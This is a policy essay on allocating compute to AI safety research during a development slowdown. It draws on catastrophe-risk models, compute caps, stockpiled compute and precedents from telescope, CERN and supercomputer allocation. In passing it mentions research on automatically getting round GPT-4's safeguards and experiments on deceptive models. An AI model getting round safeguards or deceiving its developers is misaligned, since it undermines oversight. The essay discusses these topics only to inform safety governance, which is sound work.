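Gan gets a lower chance of catastrophe by using the safety compute early. Under one rule, the lab gives safety 25.8% of its compute until it has covered 30% of the capability range, then returns to 5%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 52%, compared with 57.7% under the constant rule, and customers lose no more in total. A finer schedule starts with more than a third of compute in safety, cuts that share at every stage, and returns to 5% halfway through the range. This lowers the risk to 51%. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to about 14%.

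Safety knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later. The lab also has fewer chips and weaker models early in the period, so customers lose less when it diverts a given share of compute from them. But Gan assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute, not the number of chips. Under this assumption, the lab learns no more per month from a 25% share in month 18 than in month 0, despite using eight times as many chips. This makes early safety work look more efficient. Gan acknowledges that if learning also rises with the number of chips, the advantage from compute growth disappears, though the other advantages of early safety work remain.

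The AI Futures Project thinks time is worth more late in the takeoff period, when smarter AIs can do alignment research. In Gan's model, a lab should put compute into safety early unless safety research becomes more than three times as productive over the period. That could easily happen, since AI agents are already running alignment experiments. A lab could still put a lot of compute into safety early and slow down late, because how it divides its chips is a separate decision from when it slows down.

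The risk figures depend on assumed inputs. The AI Futures Project offered the 75% "for the sake of example", along with a guess that a careful slowdown could reduce it to 40%. Gan took the 40% to be the result of a 12-month pause at the start and inferred from it how productive safety research must be. Gan also assumed the 50/5/45 split and the tenfold rise in research productivity. Nobody has measured how much an extra GPU-hour of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. The model is useful for comparing ways to allocate a given sacrifice, but it is not evidence that the real risk is 75% or that any rule would bring it to 51%.

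In the same model, the risk depends heavily on what people are willing to give up. If the service budget is tripled and research cuts are allowed, the best schedule Gan found lowers the risk from 75% to between 28% and 34%, depending on what happens to the research chips afterwards.

### Does less research compute mean slower progress?

Every proposal to cap capability research assumes that a lab with fewer chips for research will make slower progress. The best recent evidence on this assumption is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which at first seems to contradict it.

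*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. If a lab can double its pace mostly by using AI, taking away chips may not slow it much.

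The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out only training compute, and labs also use many chips for experiments. If AI makes researchers twice as productive at thinking up and coding ideas, a sensible lab will roughly double the compute it uses to test them. In the formula where progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, doubling both doubles the pace (2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2), and compute accounts for 45% of the speedup. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to extra research compute.

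This argument concerns what Anthropic had reason to do, and no published figure shows that it did so. Tadepalli assumes that each extra GPU-hour costs the same as the last. Anthropic says demand for its compute has exceeded capacity, so chips for more experiments had to come from customers or training. The cost of each extra GPU-hour may therefore have risen steeply. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI would get its full 80% if each doubling of research compute raised the cost of the next GPU-hour about 2.5-fold. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how its research compute has changed each quarter.

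AI assistants need chips, just as experiments do. Dean and Larsen count internal coding agents as capability research when the agents work on it, so their cap limits AI labour as well as experiments. The cap would cut capability research from 66% of compute to 15%. If people did all the work and their number stayed the same, the formula implies that progress would continue at 51% of its old pace. If AI did all the work on the capped chips, labour and experiments would both shrink, and the pace would fall to 23%. Real labs are somewhere in between and are moving towards the second case, so METR's finding, taken at face value, makes a compute cap look more effective.

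Efficiency gains are the main reason a compute cut might not slow progress much. A lab with fewer chips has strong reasons to choose its experiments better and run its agents on less compute. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within the next year, and researchers may find ways to do without compute they once considered essential. Still, it would be surprising if progress barely slowed after a cut of more than three quarters.

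### One cap for everyone, or a managed slowdown?

A uniform cap gives every lab the same percentage at every stage. A managed slowdown changes the restrictions as capabilities or risks change. The AI Futures Project prefers a managed slowdown if a government can run it well, because a constant share slows progress most when slowing down is least useful. In Gan's equations, after a cut from 66% to 15%, the lab begins the takeoff period at about 48% of its full-speed pace. By the end, it moves at 82% of the pace a full-speed lab would have at the same capability, because it gets there later and has more chips by then. Most of the extra months therefore come early, when models are weaker and less dangerous.

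*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* makes a related case against a complete pause, because a pause could use up the available time before the critical capabilities arrive. It recommends layers of limits on research compute that change as AI advances, plus a tax on deploying models above a certain capability. IFP, a Washington think tank, would wait longer, setting risk thresholds for automated AI research and moving compute and talent to customers or safety only after a company crossed one. This avoids a costly, unnecessary slowdown, but by the time a government agrees that a company has crossed one threshold, the company may have crossed the next.

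A managed slowdown that caps risk also rewards safer designs, while one that caps compute does not. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a compute rule fixes when each capability arrives but leaves the risk uncertain, and a risk ceiling does the reverse. Meeting both a risk ceiling and a deadline can be impossible. In Gan's scenario, the final model without protection is 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Getting it under the ceiling would take 17.2 months even if all compute went to safety research, and the deadline allows 30 months for all work. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

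A uniform cap is much harder to abuse than limits based on risk assessments. A hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and bias in an assessor's judgement would be hard to prove. A company that uses 30% of its chips for capabilities when the limit is 15% has plainly broken the rule, assuming auditors can see the chips.

One compromise is the "quasi-conditional" pacing Lifland describes, in which regulators adjust the limits from time to time without committing to a formula. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, LessWrong, 2026) compares compute caps with waiting periods before a lab may use a new model for AI research. It rates caps as about as good or slightly better, and favors combining the two if politics allows. A cap slows progress immediately, while a nine-month waiting period slows it more at high capability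 levels, where the cap is weakest. Combining them seems the most sensible place to start. Governments could impose a uniform cap now, lower it on a published schedule as capabilities rise, and add a waiting period as soon as auditors can enforce one.

A cap on capability research that only American companies obey has to leave them ahead of China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that such a cap is possible because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute. If Chinese developers put 66% of their compute into capability research, the United States would still have about twice as much capability compute as China under a 15% cap, but only about two thirds as much under a 5% cap. These are national totals, and Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies can't. Still, the comparison suggests that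 the United States could hold to a 15% cap without Chinese cooperation, but probably not to a 5% cap for long.

### The danger of stockpiled compute

Companies that move chips off capability research can move them back within days if an agreement collapses. The AI Futures Project calls these chips "dry tinder". The term also covers chips that were serving customers, since those can run experiments and AI researchers too.

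In Gan's model, waiting loses little because compute keeps growing, but that growth also causes this danger. When compute quadruples in a year, a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its compute, instead of half, to make the same capability progress it would have made starting on time, and it can use the rest for safety. If it still puts half its compute into capability research, it progresses twice as fast as it would have a year earlier.

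The effect could be enormous over a long agreement. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines the AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement lasting until 2040. Under the plan, total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The plan's designers estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and might take a day if it failed in 2040. These speeds depend heavily on how strongly progress responds to compute. With Gan's square root instead, the year would shrink to about five weeks in 2033 and just under four days in 2040, which is still too fast for anyone to supervise AI development properly.

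Unused algorithms accumulate too. Under the plan, an international consortium decides which published methods are too dangerous to use. Forethought notes that a country that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden ones almost at once. Lifland explains that a slowdown that only delays training runs has a similar problem, because researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime and the next approved run produces a sudden jump in capabilities. Capping all capability research limits this buildup, because the experiments that produce better methods also need compute.

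For international agreements, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". As the name suggests, each side's chips would be destroyed if the deal broke down. The Project considers this less important for a domestic slowdown, which can last only about a year before a rival catches up. By then compute might have quadrupled, and a renewed race would run perhaps two or three times as fast as before. That is worrying but much less extreme than the 2040 case, and what was learned about safety during the year would offset some of the danger.

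A long agreement therefore needs to limit the total number of chips, as well as what companies do with them. Customers would lose the most from that limit, because they would have received most of the extra chips. The limit would probably still be worth it for a ten-year agreement, since a growing stock of chips would otherwise make a violation more dangerous each year.

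## How do telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers divide scarce time?

Once a rule has set safety's share of compute, somebody still has to choose among the safety projects, much as astronomers choose every year among requests for time on the Hubble and Webb space telescopes. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) selects the observations for both and publishes enough about its rules and results for an outsider to follow a request from start to finish.

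### One request at the Webb telescope

Suppose a team wanted 40 hours on Webb to study the atmosphere of a planet around another star, and applied in Cycle 5, the fifth yearly round. *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026) describes that round. STScI issued the call for proposals on 1 August 2025 and closed it on 15 October. It received 2,930 proposals and disqualified 75, for reasons such as exceeding the page limit or revealing who had written them.

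The type of review then depended on the size of the request. Reviewers graded most requests of up to 20 hours without meeting, and two executive committees handled those over 130 hours. The 40-hour request went to one of 18 discussion panels. Panel members first graded the proposals assigned to them separately, then met online for four days in February 2026 to discuss the highest-graded 30–35% and grade them again.

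Each panel's pool of hours was proportional to the hours its applicants requested. Teams requested 99,782 hours and STScI granted 8,009, so a panel with requests for 5,000 hours could expect a pool of about 400, enough for ten 40-hour projects. Each panel ranked its best proposals until their requests added up to twice its pool, which left substitutes in case some dropped out.

Under this rule, a field with more requests gets more time, so STScI doesn't have to decide whether planets matter more than galaxies. It would be a bad way to divide compute between safety and capability research, because capability teams can always think of a larger training run and would win most of the chips just by asking. A cap or a minimum share has to be set first, and panels can then divide the compute within that limit.

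Under STScI's *HST Proposal Selection Procedures*, Hubble's reviewers give each project three equally weighted grades, one for its importance within its narrow field, one for its importance outside that field, and one for whether Hubble is suitable and the plan feasible. Part of the third grade is whether astronomers have already done what they can with ground-based telescopes. A lab could similarly ask whether an experiment needs a frontier model or would work as well on a small one. Hubble's reviewers are also told to accept or reject each request as it stands, so a team that asks for 40 orbits gets 40 or none.

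The panels only advise STScI's director, who received the Webb recommendations on 5 March and had the final say. Applicants heard on 13 March. STScI's staff then began checking the technical details of the chosen observations and looking for repeats of earlier ones. They leave the detailed check until this stage so they don't have to do it for the 91% of proposals that fail. The cycle started on 1 July, eleven months after the call. Webb can see a given target only at certain times of year, so some observations will run past the end of the cycle in June 2027, and observations left over from earlier cycles take up about 20% of this one.

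The data go to a public archive. Anyone can immediately use the data from 28% of the hours in Cycle 5. The other teams get a period of exclusive access so that they can publish before their rivals. Hubble's largest programmes get this period only if the team requests and justifies it, according to STScI's *HST Proposal Categories*. Once the exclusive period ends, other astronomers can use the data even if the team never writes a paper. In Cycle 5, STScI also accepted 24 proposals for archival research, most of them using data already in the archive.

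STScI accepted only 70 of the proposals for 20 to 50 hours, so the 40-hour request had about a one in 14 chance. The system is still fairly open to newcomers, as 46% of the lead investigators who won time had never led a Webb project before.

### How oversubscribed are the telescopes?

Oversubscription is the ratio of time requested to time available. It reached 18 for Webb's next round, Cycle 6, according to the latest figure in STScI's *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity*, a news page for Webb's users. A year earlier, according to STScI's *Another Record Proposal Submission from JWST Observers* (2025), teams had asked for 101,751 hours before any disqualifications, so demand rose by 36% in one year. Hubble is less crowded. STScI (2026) counted 780 observing proposals for Hubble's Cycle 34, and STScI expected to have up to 2,700 orbits to give out, each about an hour and a half long.

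| Round | Time requested | Time available | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb Cycle 5 | 99,782 hours | 8,009 hours | 12.5 |
| Webb Cycle 6 | 138,460 hours | 7,700 hours | 18 |
| Hubble Cycle 33 | 17,647 orbits | 2,731 orbits | 6.5 |
| Hubble Cycle 34 | 20,487 orbits | 2,700 orbits | 7.6 |

A frontier lab could publish the same ratio for its safety teams. Readers would have to interpret it carefully, because requesting time takes little effort and a high ratio doesn't show that the projects are good. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz do believe, however, that many excellent proposals were turned down in Cycle 5.

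Copying the whole process would be a mistake, though. About 550 scientists helped choose Webb's programme, roughly one for every 15 hours of telescope time, and the process took most of a year. If a safety team waited eleven months for chips, the company would already have replaced the models the team's experiment was designed for. A lab would need much smaller panels and rounds of a few weeks.

### Other ways to share a machine

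Large telescopes on the ground often belong to several countries or universities. Each partner typically gets a share of the nights based on its contribution, and its own committee allocates them. This makes the telescope easier to fund, but a mediocre project from one partner can get a night that a better project from another partner needed. Companies that jointly funded a cluster for safety research would probably want the same arrangement and would have the same problem. STScI also reports Webb's results by partner. In Cycle 5, teams led from European Space Agency countries won 26.5% of the hours, and Canadian-led teams won 5.6%.

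Observatory directors can also grant discretionary time outside the regular competition, for a discovery that can't wait for the next call or a small test that might justify a larger request. Since no panel has ranked these projects against others, outsiders need some way to see where the time went. STScI's *JWST 6564 Program Information* is the public record of one such grant, 17.5 hours to photograph interacting galaxies. It lists the proposal, the lead investigator, the six months of exclusive access and any later changes to the hours. A lab could keep a similar record of the compute its managers grant directly.

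Synchrotrons are particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays, which researchers use to study everything from proteins to battery materials. Scientists who win beam time in open competition usually get it free but are expected to publish. A company that wants to keep its results private can buy time instead, typically at a rate that covers the full cost of running the machine. A minimum safety share could work similarly. Research that a company publishes would count towards the minimum, while research it keeps private would have to use the rest of its compute. The AI Futures Project's minimum already works roughly like this.

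The US Department of Energy divides time on its leadership supercomputers, the largest it opens to outside scientists, among three programmes. INCITE gives large amounts of time to ambitious projects from any field of science. ALCC gives more weight to the department's own missions, such as energy research. The directors of the computing centres hand out the remaining time, often to teams that need to adapt their software to the machine before they can apply for more. With separate pools, a project the government needs soon doesn't have to outrank basic research to get time. In an AI lab, separate pools would prevent urgent checks on the next model from crowding out interpretability work that takes years to produce results, which might happen under a single ranking.

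The ACCESS programme, funded by the National Science Foundation, shares out time on university supercomputers. Researchers can get a small allocation quickly with a short project description, while the largest allocations require a full proposal and a panel review. A lab would need a similar system because AI experiments vary so much in size. A panel review of a 400-GPU-hour training experiment would cost more than it saved, but a full-scale pretraining run deserves at least as much scrutiny as a request for a week on the Webb telescope.

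Projects don't always use the time they are awarded. NERSC, a Department of Energy supercomputing centre in California, has taken back hours partway through the year from projects that had used few of theirs, so that others could use them before they expired. An AI lab would have good reason to do the same, because unused GPU-hours can't be recovered. But a safety team that fears losing its hours may run pointless jobs to keep them, and a team that spends two months designing one careful experiment can look idle.

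### How CERN judges requests for bulk computing

These panels mostly judge single projects. A lab's safety department would more likely ask for compute in bulk, to cover hundreds of experiments that nobody has designed yet. The closest precedent is at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where four large experiments, ALICE, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb, record particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). They reconstruct and simulate these collisions on a grid of over a million processor cores at 167 sites in 42 countries, according to CIEMAT, a Spanish research centre. Countries pledge capacity to the grid every year.

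The Computing Resources Scrutiny Group advises the countries that supply the computers on how much computing the experiments need. Each year, according to CERN's *LHC Computing Resources Scrutiny Group (CRSG)*, the group examines the previous year's accounts and what each experiment did with its resources. It then reviews the requests for the next year and compares them with what countries have pledged. It doesn't decide whether the physics is worth doing, because each experiment already has an approved scientific programme. Under its founding rules, quoted in CERN (2008), it also isn't expected to mediate between the experiments and the countries.

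This review is quick compared with those for space telescopes. In 2024 the experiments submitted their reports by 13 February. The group, made up of ten scientists and a secretary, sent written questions, met each experiment's computing staff and let the experiments correct factual errors in a draft (CERN, 2024). It finished on 8 April, less than eight weeks after it started. One team of referees examined both ATLAS and CMS, which have similar aims, so that both faced the same standard.

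*Computing Resources Scrutiny Group* (Allton, Christakoglou and colleagues, 2024) contains the results. The table gives processing in thousands of HS23-years. HS23 is a benchmark score based on real physics software, so a year on a faster processor counts for more than a year on a slower one, whereas GPU-hours don't adjust for speed.

| Experiment | Recommended for 2023 | Used in 2023 | Recommended for 2024 | Requested for 2025 |
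|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALICE | 1,705 | 1,661 | 1,880 | 2,100 |
| ATLAS | 3,917 | 6,212 | 4,304 | 4,733 |
| CMS | 2,870 | 4,907 | 3,510 | 4,180 |
| LHCb | 1,363 | 1,402 | 1,115 | 1,779 |

The group endorsed all four requests for 2025 in full, including LHCb's increase of 60%, and had also endorsed all four in its April 2018 review. But some of the pressure on experiments comes before the final request. Allton, Breton and colleagues (2018), in *Computing Resources Scrutiny Group*, record that ALICE cut its processing request for 2019 by 25% between the October and April rounds, though they don't credit the group with the cut. The group had previously declined to make a recommendation on part of ALICE's request for 2018 because it hadn't received enough information, and such a refusal gives an experiment a strong reason to return with better numbers. Cass, Flynn and colleagues (2013), in *Computing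 Resources Scrutiny Group*, say that ALICE had also adjusted its stated needs for 2012 to match expected pledges, at the group's request.

Referees can check much of a request with arithmetic. LHCb expected the collider to run for 6.3 million seconds in 2025, while the experiment saved about 10 gigabytes of data a second. That comes to 63 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Storing two copies takes 126 petabytes of tape, the amount LHCb requested for the new data. A referee who doubts the total can challenge the running time, the data rate or the need for a second copy. The processing estimates were less certain because LHCb had extrapolated them from earlier runs, and the referees asked it to redo them with measurements from 2024.

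Past use affects the decision but doesn't determine it. LHCb used only 38% of the tape recommended for it in 2023, and a strict use-it-or-lose-it rule would have sharply cut its next allocation. But a vacuum accident at the collider had kept part of its detector from operating properly, so it had collected little useful data. The group accepted this explanation and supported the large increase. A safety team whose main experiment had to wait for a delayed model would deserve the same treatment, which an automatic rule wouldn't provide.

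The group also looks at whether the experiments use their resources well. In 2023, processors working on ALICE's newer analyses were busy only 60% of the time, compared with more than 85% for ATLAS's work on the grid. The group asked ALICE to assign more people to the problem and report its cause. For storage, Cass and colleagues wanted to measure how often the data was used, since a full disk might hold files that nobody opened. By 2018 the group was publishing charts of data that nobody had used for three, six and twelve months. LHCb had used such monitoring to clear 3.8 petabytes, or 11% of its disk space. An AI lab could fill its safety cluster with experiments and still learn little, so auditors might ask how many of the results anyone had analysed.

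Comparing similar experiments is probably the group's best tool. In 2018 it noticed that ATLAS was asking for 29% more disk than CMS at the large regional centres and 38% more at the smaller ones. CMS had developed more compact data formats. The group approved ATLAS's request but urged it to look for similar savings. By 2024 ATLAS had adopted compact formats too. Referees with inside access to two AI labs could ask similar questions, such as why one needs three times as much compute as the other to monitor its agents. But they would be passing one company's good methods on to its competitor, which is a much bigger problem than sharing methods between two groups of physicists.

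In the same review, the group asked each experiment what it would do if running conditions raised its needs by 20%. ALICE said it would store the extra data on tape and process it later. ATLAS said it would move some of the work to other centres, which would take half of one person's time. Asking this question is an easy way to find out what people really need, and a lab's safety teams could answer it in an afternoon.

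In 2023, ATLAS used 59% more processing than the group recommended and CMS used 71% more, mostly by running simulations on spare capacity. If that capacity disappears, the simulations just finish later. Safety research could use spare chips in the same way, because many experiments can stop and restart without much loss. Dean and Larsen's hypothetical AI company could run them on the 7% of its compute that sits idle until someone else needed the chips.

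The main weakness of the comparison is that safety research has no equivalent of LHCb's 63 petabytes. Referees can check how much compute one training experiment uses and multiply it by the number planned, but they can't calculate how many experiments it will take to find out whether a model is deceiving its developers. A scrutiny group for AI could therefore catch padding and waste, but somebody else would still have to choose safety's share. Even at CERN, the group can only make recommendations. In 2017, countries pledged CMS just 88% of the processing the group thought it needed.

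### Making room for urgent events

A star can explode or two neutron stars collide without warning, and the best data may be available for only a few days. Observatories plan for such events through target-of-opportunity proposals. A team applies in the regular round for time to observe an event that hasn't happened yet. If the panel approves, the team can activate its programme when a suitable event occurs, and the observatory makes room in its schedule.

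A disruptive target-of-opportunity activation comes at such short notice that staff have to rebuild an existing schedule, while a non-disruptive one leaves them time to fit it in. Observatories limit disruptive activations. At Hubble, a proposal first has to rank high enough within its own panel. If the successful proposals together would exceed the limit on disruptive activations, STScI uses the panels' rankings to drop some of them. For Webb's Cycle 5, STScI accepted seven of 116 target-of-opportunity proposals, with a total of 31 non-disruptive activations and one disruptive activation.

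Urgent defensive work could follow the same pattern. A team that fixes software flaws might get advance approval to take 5,000 chips for three days when somebody discovers a serious flaw in a widely used program. Reviewers could settle beforehand what counts as serious and who decides, so nobody would have to argue about it while attackers were already at work. The team would report afterwards on what it did, and a false alarm would count toward the number of times it may take the chips.

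Limits on such emergencies could be much looser than Webb's. Each would take 360,000 GPU-hours, so one a month would take 4.3 million a year. A company with a million chips has almost 8.8 billion GPU-hours a year, about 2,000 times as many. Interruptions also do less damage to computing than to astronomy. A training run can be saved and resumed later, but a telescope that turns away from a planet passing in front of its star may have to wait months for another chance.

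The events are hard to name in advance. Astronomers know what a supernova looks like, but the next serious attack may be of a kind that no proposal anticipated, and discretionary compute would have to cover it. A trigger as vague as "a threat to national security" would let a company call almost any work urgent, so each approval should specify the type of event, the amount of compute and the date when normal use resumes.

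### What these systems depend on

Shared facilities work as well as they do partly because the operator controls the machine. STScI plans every Hubble and Webb observation, so a team can't take more hours than it won or switch targets during its observing time. An AI company has the same control over its own chips, so an outside panel that allocated them could only find out later whether the company had followed its decisions. The company's capability teams would also compete for compute with the projects the panel was trying to protect.

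Applicants also have to accept the panel's authority. Astronomers put up with rejection because the reviewers are fellow scientists, they can apply again next year, and they can't get time on the Webb telescope anywhere else. A safety team inside a lab might accept a panel for similar reasons. But the lab itself already owns its chips. Complying would mean giving up something valuable and might help a competitor, so the lab would probably obey an unwelcome decision only if the law required it.

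Publication keeps the allocation of telescope time accountable over the years. When Webb's data become public, other astronomers can see what a team did with its hours, and reviewers in the next round know which kinds of project produced good results. AI safety teams could publish only part of their work, because some findings would help attackers get round a model's safeguards and others would help rivals build a stronger model.

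The condition that mistakes be harmless is entirely absent in a slowdown. If a telescope panel picks a dull project, astronomy loses 40 hours of observing time and nobody outside the field notices. If a compute panel approves capability research that looks like safety research, the result could be a more dangerous model that harms people with no connection to the panel. Reviewers of AI projects would therefore sometimes have to reject excellent science because it could be dangerous, while a telescope committee has reason to reject excellent science only when it runs out of time to allocate.

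## Who would decide how the compute is used?

If a slowdown reserves compute for safety research, someone has to decide how large the safety share should be and which projects get it. Setting the share means deciding how much revenue and progress to give up for a lower chance of catastrophe. That is a political choice, which a government might revisit once a year. Choosing projects means judging, for example, whether researchers would learn anything new from an experiment on deceptive models. A lab makes such judgments every week, while a legislature would be very bad at them.

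The people who divide safety compute among projects probably shouldn't also decide how much of it there is, because they will usually want more to hand out. The astronomers who rank proposals for the Webb telescope, for example, don't set NASA's budget. A company has the opposite bias, because it can't use a chip that is running safety experiments to earn money or catch up with a competitor.

### The candidates

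| Body | Source of authority | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Risk of capture or abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company, under a legal minimum | It owns the chips, and the law fixes only the total | Knows its own models best | Profits from capability research | Relabels product work as safety, or avoids projects that might embarrass it |
| A government agency | Statute | Must hire people whom labs pay far more | Wants its country to stay ahead | Officials favour or punish particular companies |
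| An independent scientific panel | A law or contract that makes its decisions binding | Strong, though many specialists work for labs | Members may want the compute themselves | Established researchers reward work like their own |
| Nonprofits that receive donated compute | They control what donors give them | Strong in some fields, with little access to frontier models | They depend on donors | Companies donate to friendly groups |
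| A body set up by several states | Treaty | Can recruit worldwide | Each member wants its rivals to slow down more | Deadlock, or spying under cover of inspection |

A company can choose safety projects faster and with more knowledge than anyone else, because its researchers know how its newest model has been behaving and can start an experiment the same day. But even with a legal minimum for safety compute, executives could fill the safety share with work that also improves the product, while delaying experiments that might hold up a release. The law could reduce this problem by making the head of safety research, rather than the head of product, responsible for the choice. It could also require the company to keep a list of the safety requests it turned down.

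A government agency could set the safety share, but it would have more trouble choosing projects. Its conflict of interest would be greatest if the government built frontier AI itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a single American project under direct government control. Under the proposal, Congress would give a board of technical experts binding power over key decisions, such as whether to train a new model. A separate team would estimate the risks, so that the people managing them don't assess their own work. These protections are sensible, but the government would be deciding how much to slow itself down while racing a foreign rival, and a president in a hurry could put heavy pressure on the board.

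The closest precedent in computing for an independent panel is the US Department of Energy's INCITE programme. A panel of international experts in each discipline judges the science, while the computing centres check whether each team is technically ready. An awards committee then uses both assessments to make the final choice. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026) reports that the committee received 143 proposals this year, requesting more than 141 million node-hours (a node is one server, usually with several GPUs). The committee also reserves 10% of its allocable time for early-career researchers, which limits how much established groups can take. A panel for a private lab would need a statute or a contract to make its rankings binding.

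There is no good precedent for an international body that assigns a company's chips. The AI Futures Project expects that the United States and China would find it harder to agree on auditors than the American government would find it to choose them alone. The two countries would surely argue even more about which experiments deserve compute. They could avoid most of this by agreeing only on a minimum share of compute for safety and letting each country choose its own projects. Each side would still have to trust that the other's safety research was real, which would be easier if both published it.

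### Public and charitable programmes

Several programmes already give AI researchers compute they couldn't otherwise afford. These programmes are tiny compared with a frontier lab, but they have had to decide who allocates the compute.

The largest American example is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) coordinates. It offers time on federally funded supercomputers, and cloud services and model access that companies contribute. NSF says the pilot has supported over 800 research projects since 2024, with more than 25 private-sector partners. The agency is now setting up a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to take over from the pilot.

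*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) describes how scientists apply for compute. They submit a proposal of up to three pages, which at least two reviewers assess. A committee with a representative from every organisation that provides resources then matches successful projects to machines. The committee can change the amount of compute or move a project to another machine, and applicants hear back within three months. A smaller start-up request, for testing software before a full application, takes two weeks.

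Giving every provider a seat on the allocation panel would be bad for safety research, although it would be practical because providers know what their machines can do. A scientist who wants to show that a company's model deceives its users shouldn't have to describe the plan to that company first. NAIRR partly addresses this by letting applicants who want only government-funded machines ask to be hidden from the private partners. A safety programme could hide applicants by default.

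According to Michael and Middelkoop, the federally supported machines in NAIRR had about 1,360 GPUs of the H100 generation in September 2025, and other research programmes used some of the same machines. One sample request that they call excellent is for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus 25,000 hours on another type of chip. Anthropic's safety research, by the earlier estimate, has the equivalent of 40,000 H100s and would use 50,000 GPU-hours in an hour and a quarter.

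NAIRR's short history also shows how unreliable donated compute can be. By September 2025, contributions from Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Nvidia's cloud service were paused. Priorities had also changed. The NAIRR Pilot's first call emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", but only one of the six focus areas in the 2025 list included safety, and it combined interpretability, security and trust with AI methods for scientific discovery. Governments often change their priorities without any abuse of power, but researchers can't plan a three-year safety project around a priority that may last eighteen months, so a law should fix the purpose of any public safety pool.

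Compute alone also doesn't cover researchers' salaries. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells applicants to bring their own research funding, so a young researcher with a good idea but no salary can't take advantage of the offer.

Britain has tried both approaches. Its AI Research Resource is a set of public supercomputers, the largest of which, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. When the government announced the machine in 2023, it promised its own AI safety institute priority access. This means the institute doesn't have to compete with other researchers for time on the machine whenever it tests a model, but an agency that both sets the priorities and uses the machine has an interest in the result. The same institute, now called the AI Security Institute, also runs the Alignment Project, which gives researchers money as well as cloud credits and so solves the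 salary problem. However, the project's backers include Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, so the institute has to make sure that it considers proposals critical of a donor as fairly as any others.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, runs a computing cluster reserved for safety research, and its staff decide who gets access. Under the *CAIS Compute Cluster Policies*, a researcher with an approved project can use any number of GPUs, but scheduling software gives lower priority to jobs that need many at once, and no job can run for more than 48 hours without special permission. Researchers must report on their work three times a year, shortly after the deadlines of the main AI conferences, or lose access. Anyone who runs an unapproved project faces suspension.

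The policies also exclude work that improves general capabilities, even if safety improves as a result. That is stricter than most definitions of safety research, and CAIS can be strict because nobody has a legal right to its chips. Even so, the papers it lists include WebArena, which introduced a set of simulated websites for developing and testing autonomous agents. CAIS may have had good reasons to support it, since people who study the safety of agents need somewhere to run them. But the example suggests that even a small, committed staff with a strict rule will approve some work that also helps capability researchers.

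According to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster* page, the cluster has 80 A100 GPUs, an older and slower chip than the H100. It has supported about 100 papers, including well-known work on automatically getting round the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. That is a lot of research for 80 GPUs, which provide about 700,000 GPU-hours a year, an amount 40,000 GPUs would provide in less than 18 hours. The center's earlier form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, listed 256 A100s and offered places mainly to professors. The cluster has since shrunk by more than two thirds, and CAIS isn't accepting new outside applications.

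The AI Futures Project's idea of letting companies donate safety compute to nonprofits could very quickly give nonprofits much more of it. One per cent of Anthropic's estimated 40,000 safety chips is 400, five times as many as CAIS has. Donors shouldn't choose the recipients, though, or nonprofits will learn which findings donors like. Companies could put donated hours into a common pool, and a panel with no members from the donors could distribute them. A twentieth of Anthropic's safety compute would give the pool 2,000 chips, more than NAIRR has in its H100-generation machines, and would barely affect the company's own safety teams.

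### Could teams trade compute instead?

Every system described so far relies on somebody to judge other people's needs. NASA tried a different approach with Cassini, the spacecraft it launched towards Saturn in 1997. The teams building its scientific instruments had to share fixed amounts of money, mass, electrical power and data rate, and the project's managers let them trade these with one another.

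A manager who divides a scarce resource doesn't know what each team needs, and the teams have reasons not to say. *Using computerized exchange systems to solve an allocation problem in project management* (Ledyard, Porter and Rangel, 1994) describes this as the central difficulty in managing a large research project. Teams ask for too much because they expect to get less than they request. *Bidding Your Way to the Launch Pad* (Wessen and Porter, 2013) points out that they also appeal whenever they lose, since an appeal takes only some time and a few slides. Managers usually keep a reserve for teams in trouble, and *Cassini Free Market Resource Allocation* (Matson, 2011) explains how that reserve makes things worse. The first team to announce a crisis gets it, while a team that struggles on quietly may find nothing left. Teams with spare resources hide them so that the manager won't take them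 away. People who have worked on a shared GPU cluster will recognise these problems.

Matson, Cassini's project scientist, had another reason to want a new approach. For about half a dozen instruments, everyone who could give expert advice already worked on one of the instrument teams, so any panel of experts would have been judging its own requests. Frontier AI safety has much the same problem, because so many of the specialists work for the labs.

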